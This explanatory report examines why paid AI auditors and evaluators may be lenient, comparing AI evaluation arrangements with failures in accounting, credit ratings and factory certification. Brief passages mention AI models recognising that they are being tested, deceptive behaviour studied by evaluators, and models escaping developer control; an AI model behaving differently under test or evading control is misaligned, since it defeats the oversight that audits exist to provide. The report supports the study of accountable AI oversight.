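# Incentive problems in AI audits and third-party evaluations

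## Who audits AI companies, and who chooses, pays and admits the auditors?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI model, or of the company that builds it, by people who do not work for that company. Non-profit laboratories, government institutes, certification firms and accountants all offer audits, and demand is rising. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The company under audit, or auditee, is usually the model's developer, and in most arrangements it also picks the auditor, pays it, or decides what it may see. Each of those powers gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

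People who rely on AI models have little choice but to trust someone else's assessment of them. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who compares this to buying a vacuum cleaner. The buyer does not inspect the battery because an independent laboratory has already tested it for fire risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why trying out a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) is a poor substitute for independent testing. Developers may run some dangerous systems only in-house, or give selected customers versions with fewer safeguards. They withhold details of weapons-related risks, often with good reason, since an attacker could use them. Published test results seldom include the exact test conditions, and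 readers cannot tell whether the developer softened or left out bad results. Even with full disclosure, few buyers, insurers or legislators could interpret the evidence.

When customers cannot tell which AI developers spend heavily on safeguards, the market tends to penalize those that do, because developers that spend little can publish the same assurances. Governments face a similar problem. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents this approach as a way to gather evidence about a technology that changes too fast for fixed rules.

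An outside auditor helps the public judge whether a model is safe only if it would fail some models. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of every 100 models are safe enough to release. If an auditor passes all 100, a model that passes still has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. If it passes the 70 safe models and half of the 30 unsafe ones, the chance rises to 70 out of 85, or 82 per cent. If it passes the 70 safe models and only three unsafe ones, the chance is 70 out of 73, or 96 per cent.

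Outsiders cannot judge an auditor only by how often it refuses to pass a model. Developers who expect a strict auditor may fix faults beforehand, so strict and lax auditors can both have long runs of passes. Outsiders need to know how the auditor would treat a bad model, but they rarely see this happen. They have to judge by the auditor's competence and by who chose it, who pays it and who can deny it access. Other professions support that judgement with public registers, competence checks and disciplinary procedures. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends that AI auditors set up the same.

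### Four services, four verdicts

The word "audit" covers at least four services, and a good result in one says little about the others.

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its release and needs the developer's permission, because nobody else has the model at that stage. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them, lists one such evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in its *Progress Report* (2026). Each evaluation covers one version of one model and only the risks the testers chose, and it is limited by their time and tools. A dangerous result is strong evidence that the model is dangerous, but testers may get a clean result only because they missed a fault.

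Such a test misses some risks, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, and that the risk depends heavily on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, gives the example of the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which arose much earlier in development than the final version that outside testers usually see.

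A compliance audit checks whether a company did what a law, or its own published safety framework, said it would do. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from a campaign group, likens the auditors envisioned in new US state laws to accounting firms. Those laws are too recent to have produced an example, and the nearest one is voluntary. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and in 2026 METR reviewed the part of the February report on automated research and development. METR's evidence included a version with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier review, METR also interviewed key employees. METR judged Anthropic's reasoning more than whether it had followed a rule, so this was a compliance audit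 only in a loose sense.

A compliance audit checks only whether a company followed the rules it is audited against, so the result is only as informative as those rules. Brundage and colleagues observe that company frameworks often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and describe their safeguards vaguely. A company can therefore comply fully with its framework while outsiders learn little about its safety.

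Management-system certification covers how a company organises its work, including who is responsible for which decision, how staff assess risks and what happens after a failure. A certification body, an organisation that certifies compliance with a standard, examines the company's procedures and samples its records. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that the American firm Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers Anthropic's management system, not the safety of any particular Claude model.

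Conformity assessment is a legal procedure in the European Union for showing that a product meets the law's requirements before anyone sells it. Medical software was subject to it well before the EU's AI Act. In 2022, for example, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a European certificate for ChestLink, a program that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal. A notified body, which is an assessor designated by a member state, must approve software in ChestLink's risk class. The assessment covers one product, used for its stated purpose. The AI Act extends conformity assessment to other high-risk uses of AI, but for many of them the developer may carry out the assessment itself.

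### The suppliers in late 2026

Few people specialise in testing AI models. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that non-profits and government institutes together had perhaps a few hundred people working full-time on the safety of frontier models. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had substantially less. Smaller specialists include SecureBio, which assesses biological risks; Transluce, which examines the inner workings of models; and Gray Swan, FAR.AI and Haize Labs, which try to break through safeguards.

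METR, whose website now names at least 25 technical staff, relies on donations from foundations and individuals, with some support from the UK institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free model access. AVERI, which Brundage founded to promote auditing, does accept donations from current and former non-executive staff of those companies, according to Kahn. AVERI develops standards and does not audit, but its budget gives an idea of what expertise costs in this field. It set out to raise $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year.

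Certification and accounting firms, by contrast, have long experience of procedure and many staff, with more than a quarter of a million at each of the four largest accounting firms. Brundage expects existing audit and testing firms to move into AI safety, and some have begun to. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint product of the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a specialist AI insurance company. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a firm's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai runs Schellman and so has an interest in this market's growth, but concedes that knowing how models behave, as technical evaluators do, or how to examine controls and evidence, as assurance firms do, does not automatically qualify a supplier to assess a whole AI system. Anthropic uses both kinds of supplier, and its *An update on independent evaluators*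 (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as its evaluators.

### Who selects, pays, admits, scopes and publishes

Knowing the supplier's name is only a start, because the same organisation can work under very different terms. Most contracts for AI evaluations are confidential and negotiated one at a time, as Brundage and colleagues report, and those contracts settle the scope, the access and the right to publish. The usual arrangements in late 2026 look like this:

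| Service | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who controls access | Who sets the scope | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Developer, by invitation or agreement | Donors (METR), taxpayers (government institutes) or the developer | Developer | Developer and evaluator, by contract; the evaluator often designs the tests | Both, by contract; the developer can often redact |
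| Compliance audit (voluntary reviews so far) | Developer | Donors (METR) or the developer | Developer | The developer's own report or framework; under a statute, the law | The auditor in METR's reviews; elsewhere the contract |
| Management-system certification | Company | Company | Company, which risks the certificate if it withholds records | The standard fixes the criteria; the company draws the boundary | Company, which displays the certificate and keeps the full report private |
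| Conformity assessment | Developer, which acts as its own assessor or picks a notified body | Developer | Developer, under a legal duty to show its technical file to the notified body | The law fixes the requirements; the developer states the intended purpose | Developer issues a declaration; the technical file stays confidential |

In all four services, the developer chooses the evaluator. Payment varies more, and the non-profits and government institutes, unlike ordinary certifiers, do not depend on clients' fees. But evaluators with outside funding still face access dependence, meaning they need the developer's continued goodwill to reach models and internal information. METR can refuse all payment from developers and still have nothing to test if a developer denies it access.

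Developers are quite open about controlling the timing and depth of assessments. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, describes developers choosing both according to what they expect to yield useful results. It also separates three uses of an assessor: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the same safety claims by different methods, and adding expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Only the first two are checks on the developer. The third is closer to contract work, and a reader who sees "external assessor" in a safety document may not know which of the three took place.

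*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the terms of OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 with four outside organisations. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a training stage in which the model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announces that six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. If Apollo is still about the size it was in January, that is 30 to 40 per cent of its staff.

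Apollo's publication terms are unusually detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Anthropic has reserved a similar right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but it can't redact findings merely because they are unwelcome.

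### Audit-washing

Audit-washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to appear safer or more accountable than one is. Every audit leaves something out, so a narrow scope alone is not audit-washing, and a four-month study of one training run can be excellent work. The problem arises when the audience takes the verdict to cover more than the auditor examined, or when the auditor was never free to reach a different verdict. Desai describes a case with both faults, in which a firm helps design a developer's safety controls, later evaluates them under a narrow scope, and issues a favourable report that customers read as an endorsement of the whole system.

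Outsiders should be able to find out what an honest but limited audit examined, what it left out and on what terms the auditor worked. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for much of this. It would give evaluators full editorial control, bar payment that depends on the findings, bar other significant business with the developer, and require openness about methods, access and the wider terms of the evaluation. The signatories include evaluators, who would gain from such rules, but the conditions are easy to verify once the terms are public. While contracts stay confidential, outsiders often cannot tell an honest limited audit from a staged one.

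Disclosure does not prevent every kind of audit-washing. A company could publish a critical report in full, change nothing, and still get credit for inviting scrutiny. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations inside a company "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, as Krywko notes, so people can easily disagree about which audits are weak.

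Whether OpenAI's pilot amounts to audit-washing depends on how the company describes it. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the access of an employee. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements but says they fall short of that pledge. The work is an honest limited audit if OpenAI presents it as a scoped pilot, in which Apollo may state publicly what it could not examine. If OpenAI advertised it as employee-level access, or as proof that its models are safe, that would be audit-washing, even if Apollo's reports did not change.

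## Why would an auditor paid by its client be lenient?

An auditor that fails a client may lose the client's business, and one that passes a client it should have failed may lose its good name. Economists treat leniency as a bet that nobody will find out. An auditor that cares only about money stays strict when

p × L > G

where p is the chance that outsiders discover the leniency, L is what the auditor would then lose, and G is the profit it gives up by failing the client.

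A client that brings an auditor $1 million of profit a year, indefinitely, is worth $10 million today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. If the auditor would lose that client by being strict, and exposure for leniency would cost it $50 million, leniency has the higher expected profit whenever the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent.

The threshold depends on how likely the client is to leave and how soon exposure would come. If the client has only an even chance of leaving after a bad report, the auditor's expected loss from reporting the fault is $5 million, so leniency pays only if the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent. If the client is certain to leave but exposure would come five years after the audit, the $50 million loss is worth about $31 million today, and the threshold rises to 32 per cent. For the auditor to be exposed, the fault has to cause visible harm, someone has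 to trace the harm to the fault, and someone has to show that the auditor should have reported it. If each step has an even chance, the chance of exposure is one in eight.

An auditor that reports every fault it finds can still be lenient by not looking hard, which saves it money. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this choice for private regulators that a government licenses to oversee AI companies. Each regulator picks either expensive testing, which often catches unsafe companies, or cheap testing, which in the model never does. Expensive testing costs regulators more than it earns them, so they choose cheap testing unless the government intervenes. A flat subsidy for each company they oversee doesn't change their choice, because they receive it whichever kind of testing they use.

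Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch also fails in the model, because companies see how good their regulator is before they decide how safe to be. Companies with a good regulator therefore act safely, and the regulator earns no bounties. Bova and colleagues would instead pay regulators every time, except when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. This requires a government that can detect such misses. The model assumes that good testing loses money, and nobody has yet measured how far this is true of AI audits.

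### One client among many

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that an accounting firm has less reason to be lenient with one client when it has more business from other clients to lose. An auditor that already knows a client's books can do next year's audit more cheaply than a newcomer, so each existing client is a source of future profit. Bending the rules for one client puts the profit from all the others at risk.

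In the example above, the $50 million could be the value of five clients worth $10 million each. An auditor with 50 such clients would have $500 million at stake, and leniency towards one of them would pay only if the chance of exposure were below 2 per cent. When all clients are equally valuable and exposure drives all of them away, the threshold is one divided by the number of clients. By this reasoning, large audit firms should be stricter than small ones, and every firm should be most lenient towards its largest clients.

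Research on accountants supports this only in part. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite two studies in which auditors reported more conservatively on clients that were large relative to the local office. One possible reason is that a big client's collapse does more damage to the auditor's reputation, so L grows along with G. In a lecture at Maastricht University, Francis recalls that early studies found large audit firms to be better, but later ones found this only under particular conditions.

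Bank loans also provide evidence that an auditor's dependence on a client matters. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, competition among auditors fell more in some American cities than in others. Geng, Zhang and Zhou (2019) used this difference to study loan costs and found that companies paid more for their loans where auditors competed harder, especially companies that were important to their auditor's income. This was probably because banks trusted those companies' accounts less. Loan costs are only an indirect measure of audit quality, but the banks had their own money at risk.

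### When a good name is worth spending

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and the borrower usually pays them. This is the auditee-pays model, known in finance as issuer-pays. After the rating failures of 2008, economists asked why the agencies' reputations had not kept them honest.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, describe a simple version of the problem. Half of all investments are good and never default, while the other half default with some probability d. The agency has a test that gives the right answer with probability a. It announces a fee, runs the test and shows the seller the rating it proposes. The seller pays only if it wants the rating published, and no seller wants to publish a bad one. If the agency gives a good rating to an investment that it believes is bad, investors catch it only if the investment really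 is bad and then defaults. With a reputation worth R, the agency inflates the rating whenever

fee > a × d × R

Suppose the agency's test is right 90 per cent of the time, bad investments default 20 per cent of the time, and the agency's reputation is worth $50 million. The expected cost of lying is $9 million, so a fee of $10 million is enough to buy a good rating. If bad investments default 30 per cent of the time, the expected cost rises to $13.5 million. That exceeds the fee, so the agency tells the truth.

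A seller will pay a high fee only if somebody believes the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, some investors understand the rating agency's conflict of interest and ignore an inflated rating, while others believe every rating. The agency can charge more for an inflated rating when more investors are trusting. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect the least accurate ratings in booms, when buyers check less and few investments fail. They also expect the agency to favour sellers who bring large or repeated business. Better tests do not reliably help, because they make an inflated rating easier to detect but also make a good rating more valuable.

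The model assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, which the authors call "somewhat extreme". In practice an agency can often plead bad luck, so concern for its reputation is likely to restrain it less than the model predicts.

A rating agency can earn trust with accurate ratings and later profit from that trust by inflating its ratings, so a long record of honest ratings is only limited reassurance. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, show that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When those products become its main business, it is lax some of the time, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates every rating. The value of a good reputation also changes with the market. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*,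 link it to fee income, default rates and the competition to hire analysts, all of which vary between booms and recessions.

### How much a certificate reveals

An auditor can report truthfully but disclose very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that chooses in advance what it will disclose. Under certain conditions, a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard.

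For example, suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100, with an average of $50, and only the sellers know their quality. The certifier offers a certificate to all but the very worst products for slightly less than $50. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, so every seller that can get one pays for it. Because almost every product then has a certificate, buyers offer the average value of $50. The certifier keeps nearly all of that money, and buyers learn almost nothing about quality.

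Vague certificates do have the advantage of discouraging bribery. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that nobody has a reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. But if good and mediocre products get the same certificate, producers also have less reason to improve. According to *Coarse Grades*, safety certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which tests consumer products, award a pass or a fail and typically keep the exact results confidential. An AI developer whose model barely passed such a test would get the same mark as one whose model passed easily.

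### Shopping among honest auditors

Auditor shopping means seeking several auditors or opinions and using the most favourable one. It misleads the public even if every auditor is competent and honest, because the developer chooses which opinion the public sees.

Suppose three auditors test the same unsafe model independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing it. The chance that all three fail it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. In the other 49 per cent of cases, the developer has at least one pass to publish. The table applies this calculation to the earlier example, in which 70 of every 100 models are safe, and assumes that auditors always pass a safe model.

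| Auditors the developer tries | Chance that at least one passes an unsafe model | Chance that a model with a published pass is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 92% |
| 2 | 36% | 87% |
| 3 | 49% | 83% |
| 5 | 67% | 78% |
| 10 | 89% | 72% |

After ten attempts, a pass barely raises the public's initial 70 per cent confidence that the model is safe. The same audits would be very informative if the developer had to publish all of them. Only 0.8 per cent of unsafe models would pass three audits out of three, and a model that passed all three would have a 99.7 per cent chance of being safe.

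These figures assume that the auditors make independent mistakes. If they all use the same tests, they will tend to miss the same faults, so the developer gains less by shopping among them and the public learns less from a second opinion.

Skreta and Veldkamp, who published a model of shopping for credit ratings in 2009, were trying to explain why inflated ratings had appeared so late. Borrowers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, but the upward bias was recent. Their answer was that the assets had become more complex. When an asset is simple, honest agencies give it nearly the same rating and there is little to choose between. When it is complex, their estimates spread out and the best of them is further from the truth. If auditors' scores for a model typically vary by 2 points around the true value, the best of three will be about 1.7 points too high on average. If they vary by 10 points,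 it will be 8.5 points too high. (Both figures assume that errors follow a normal distribution with those standard deviations.)

Shopping for a favorable verdict is a separate problem from auditors inflating their verdicts. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, paying a rating agency before it proposes a rating removes its reason to inflate the rating, but the seller can still hide ratings it dislikes. Also requiring the seller to disclose every rating it requested prevents that. But a company can still shop by approaching only the auditor it already knows is likely to be lenient.

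### Bias that the auditor does not notice

The models of inflated ratings above assume that an auditor knows when it is being lenient. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, think that professionals often don't realize it. In what they call moral seduction, people with a conflict of interest fail to notice how much it has compromised them.

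Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this idea on 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Each auditor read five invented cases for which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor, and experience made no difference.

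These auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the title of their consent form mentioned "bias". Their client was imaginary and could not reward or punish them, so a real one might well have more influence. The same auditors also put more favourable values on the company's accounts when they imagined working for it, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

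In a further experiment, 112 people who were not professional auditors acted out the sale of an invented company. Each buyer and each seller had an agent who advised them on the price. Afterwards the agents privately told the researchers what they really thought the company was worth, and earned extra money if they came close to an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. Sellers' agents said $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents said $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.1 million, although those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

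The researchers also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a fixed fee, others a payment that depended on the price, and others the chance of more work from the same client. The type of payment had no significant effect on the agents' private estimates. This is weak evidence that money doesn't matter, because only 56 agents took part and only a few dollars were at stake. The agents had also started out as advocates for one side, which an auditor is not supposed to be. The closest parallel in AI is the firm in Desai's example, which helps a developer design its safety controls and later evaluates them.

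If bias is often unconscious, heavier penalties will do less than the inequality suggests, because a fine deters auditors who know their verdict is wrong but not those who have come to share the client's view. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore made a similar argument about accounting reform in 2002. According to a summary on Management And Accounting Web, they thought that even slight ambiguity was enough to bias a judgement, and that disclosing a conflict of interest might make auditors more biased. The experiments also give some reason to watch for bias in evaluators that take no fees, such as METR, because people can lean towards those they work with even when they gain nothing.

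### When reputation and competition do work

Many scholars are more optimistic. *Intermediaries Revisited*, an article on certification markets, reports that legal scholars usually expect reputation to make certifiers nearly infallible if they stay in business for long. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley (2014) reject the common view that credit ratings lost their value because borrowers began to pay for them. In their model, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments. Borrowers did pay for ratings for a long time without the ratings becoming obviously inflated, which supports their view and suggests that payment by the client alone is not enough to corrupt an auditor.

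An auditor paid by its client has good reason to be strict when failures come to light quickly, outsiders can trace them to the auditor, and buyers care which auditor approved a product. An auditor with many clients and a good reputation then stands to lose far more by being lenient than any one client can offer. A company with a safe product would also seek out a strict auditor, because a pass from a lenient one would not convince anyone that the product is safe.

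Competition between auditors can help or hurt. Lizzeri found that competing certifiers may end up revealing everything they know, whereas Bolton and colleagues found that two rating agencies can serve investors worse than one. The results differ largely because of their assumptions. Lizzeri assumes that certifiers commit in advance to a disclosure rule that buyers understand. In Bolton and colleagues' model, the agencies make no such commitment and some investors take ratings at face value. Competition also makes it easier for a client to leave. If a client must have an audit and only one auditor is available, the client cannot threaten to go elsewhere, so the auditor loses little by failing it.

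Regulation can also weaken market discipline. If a company needs a favourable audit to obtain a licence or a government contract, it will pay for one even if nobody believes it. The auditor can then keep its customers even after losing its credibility, unless the government checks its work.

A developer that fears a costly accident has good reason to pay for a strict private audit. It may still prefer a lenient public one, so its willingness to hear bad news in private is weak evidence that its published audits are strict.

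### How AI audits compare

Frontier AI auditors have few possible clients. Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. If one firm audited all six, earned the same from each and would lose them all if caught being lenient, then leniency to keep one client would be profitable whenever the chance of being caught was below 17 per cent. For a firm with only two of these clients, the threshold would be 50 per cent. By DeAngelo's argument, a large accounting firm should be less likely to be lenient because it has thousands of other clients to lose. That holds only if those clients would leave over a bad AI audit, and companies that hire the firm to check their accounts may not care much about one.

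Concern for reputation does least to discourage leniency about the rare disasters that matter most, because an auditor's mistakes about them can take years to come to light. Users begin trying to break a model's safeguards on the day of its release, so an auditor that approved weak ones could be embarrassed within a week. An auditor that judged a model unlikely to escape its developer's control might wait years for any evidence of whether it was right. If exposure came after ten years, the $50 million loss in the first example would be worth only $19 million today, and leniency would be profitable if the chance of exposure were below 52 per cent.

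Developers also keep changing their products, so after an accident the auditor could plausibly blame a change made since the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding is valid and withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. That would also make it easier to judge whether the auditor had been wrong.

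The lack of settled standards makes nearly all of these problems worse. Honest evaluators are more likely to disagree, so developers can more easily shop for a lenient one. Unconscious bias also has more room to affect judgments, and it is harder to prove afterwards that an auditor should have failed a model. For a similar problem with new financial products, Hunt (2009), in *Credit Rating Agencies and the “Worldwide Credit Crisis”*, proposed making a rating agency give up its profits if a type of product turned out to deserve worse ratings, unless the agency had warned that its ratings were of low quality. This works when there are thousands of similar securities to judge the ratings by. It would be harder to apply to AI audits, because only a few frontier models are released each year and a model that causes no harm may still have been unsafe.

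People harmed by a bad AI audit may also have no way to punish the auditor. Investors who lose money on a bad rating can ignore the agency's next one, but the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have bought anything from the developer or heard of its auditor. The auditor then faces consequences only if customers, courts, insurers or governments act on the victims' behalf.

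Outsiders also cannot count on self-interest to make the developer want enough testing. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion, of which the developer would pay $1 billion. A stricter audit would reduce the chance of the accident by one percentage point but delay the release, which would cost the developer $50 million. The audit would prevent $100 million of expected harm, but only $10 million of that would fall on the developer. The developer would do better financially to hire an auditor that did not insist on the delay.

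## How did certifiers fail in finance, factories and product safety?

An auditor can approve something dangerous for four reasons: it gains by being lenient, it does poor work, the client deceives it, or it does a narrow job properly while the public assumes it checked much more. These problems need different remedies. Changing who pays the auditor will not stop a client from hiding evidence, and surprise inspections will not help if the auditor already knows about the danger and approves it anyway.

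The best evidence for telling these causes apart is what the auditor knew when it signed. If its staff had already described the fault in emails, neither ignorance nor deception can fully explain the approval. If it did not know, the cause depends on whether a careful inspector would have noticed the fault and whether the job included looking for it. The causes also overlap, because an auditor that wants to keep a client may choose cheap methods or agree to leave difficult matters out of the scope.

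### Enron: fees for auditing and for advice

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by about $586 million. It had used partnerships, some of them run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts.

For 2000, Enron reported paying Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations faulted Enron's directors for letting Andersen do consulting and internal auditing while it was the outside auditor. Andersen also audited partnership deals that it had helped to arrange. An investigation commissioned by Enron's board, reprinted in a hearing record of the U.S. House of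 Representatives (2002), found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on those deals, on top of its normal audit fees.

Andersen's partners knew that Enron was a risky client. According to Fox News (2015), they discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and how much he earned from one partnership at a meeting in February 2001. They estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, judged that they could manage the risks, and kept the client. Around the same time, Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off the account.

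Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, conceded that $100 million was "a lot of money" but denied that it had made the firm less vigilant, CFO reported. The firm admitted to "honest errors". It told Congress that it had made a professional judgement about one partnership "that turned out to be wrong", according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001). It also said that Enron had concealed a side agreement about another partnership. Error and deception may explain some of the false figures, but the fees are the most likely reason the partners kept the client after discussing Fastow's conflicts.

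Enron paid Andersen $52 million, only about 0.6 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue of $9.3 billion. By DeAngelo's argument, a firm with so many other clients to lose should have been strict. But the partner in charge of the audit, David Duncan, depended on Enron far more than the firm did. A large firm's reputation may do little to restrain its staff if their own careers depend on one client.

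Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the consulting that accountants may sell to companies they audit. A complete ban would have cut the fees Enron paid its auditor by about half, but the remaining $25 million a year would still have given the auditor a strong reason to keep the client.

A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents, but no jury ever decided whether the firm had been lenient. Andersen gave up its licences and the other large accounting firms bought most of its practices, as The Washington Times recounts. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, too late to save the firm.

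### Mortgage ratings: customers who could go elsewhere

Before 2008, banks bought thousands of home loans at a time and sold investors the right to the repayments. These mortgage-backed securities came in slices, with the safest slices paid first. Banks then bundled slices from many such deals into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sliced those as well. Few investors could judge these securities themselves, so they relied on ratings from Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. The top grade, AAA, had an excellent record. The US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* cites S&P's figure that only 0.04 per cent of mortgage securities first rated AAA had defaulted by September 2007.

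S&P charged $40,000 to $135,000 to rate a mortgage security and up to $750,000 for a CDO, according to the same report. Between 2002 and 2007 the three agencies' combined annual revenue doubled to more than $6 billion. The banks chose which agencies to use, and a few banks brought many of the deals. In 2007 a UBS banker warned S&P that it would lose its residential mortgage business if its ratings were harsher than Moody's. Managers passed this pressure on to their staff. According to Truthout's *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody’s, S&P*, analysts were threatened with dismissal if they lost lucrative business.

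The ratings began to collapse in July 2007. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs on one day in January 2008. By 2010 the agencies had cut more than 90 per cent of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk (below investment grade). An AAA rating should almost never need such a large correction, even though a downgrade is a change of opinion and investors did not lose money on every security that fell to junk.

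The Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* lists other causes besides the fees, including inaccurate models, too few staff, and federal rules that let some institutions buy only highly rated investments. Those rules gave banks a reason to seek high ratings whether or not investors trusted them. The rating agencies also relied on loan data they did not verify, and some borrowers and lenders had lied about incomes.

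Poor incentives can lead to poor models. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (Raiter, 2010) puts a lack of government oversight first among the reasons for the failure. Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, told a House committee in 2008 that the company had not adopted an improved model. S&P already rated more than 90 per cent of mortgage securities, so a better model would have brought in no extra revenue.

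Payment by the issuer cannot be the whole explanation, because companies also pay for ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those ratings held up far better. Mortgage securities were newer and more complex, and came from a few large repeat customers. The models of Bolton and colleagues and of Skreta and Veldkamp both predict more trouble in those conditions. CDO slices rated by only one agency were also more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and their downgrades tended to be more severe. This is some direct evidence that banks shopped for ratings and published the most favourable one, although these slices may have differed in other ways too.

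In 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US Justice Department and a group of states. Moody's agreed to pay $864 million in 2017.

### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza: certified factories, unsafe buildings

On 11 September 2012 a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi. Three weeks earlier the Italian firm RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions. The auditors examine a company's policies, procedures and documents to ensure a safe workplace (Zaheer, *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, 2012). RINA used a local subcontractor, and an NGO coalition alleged that both companies failed to detect safety and labour abuses (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA*, 2018).

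RINA (2018) replied that the factory had complied with the standard when RINA assessed it two months before the fire, and that conditions must have changed afterwards. A Pakistani court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire, and sentenced two men to death. But arson does not explain why so many people could not get out. Survivors described locked exits and barred windows. RINA's claim that conditions changed is plausible for the exits, because a manager can unlock a door for an inspection and lock it again later, but weak for the windows, because bars are harder to hide.

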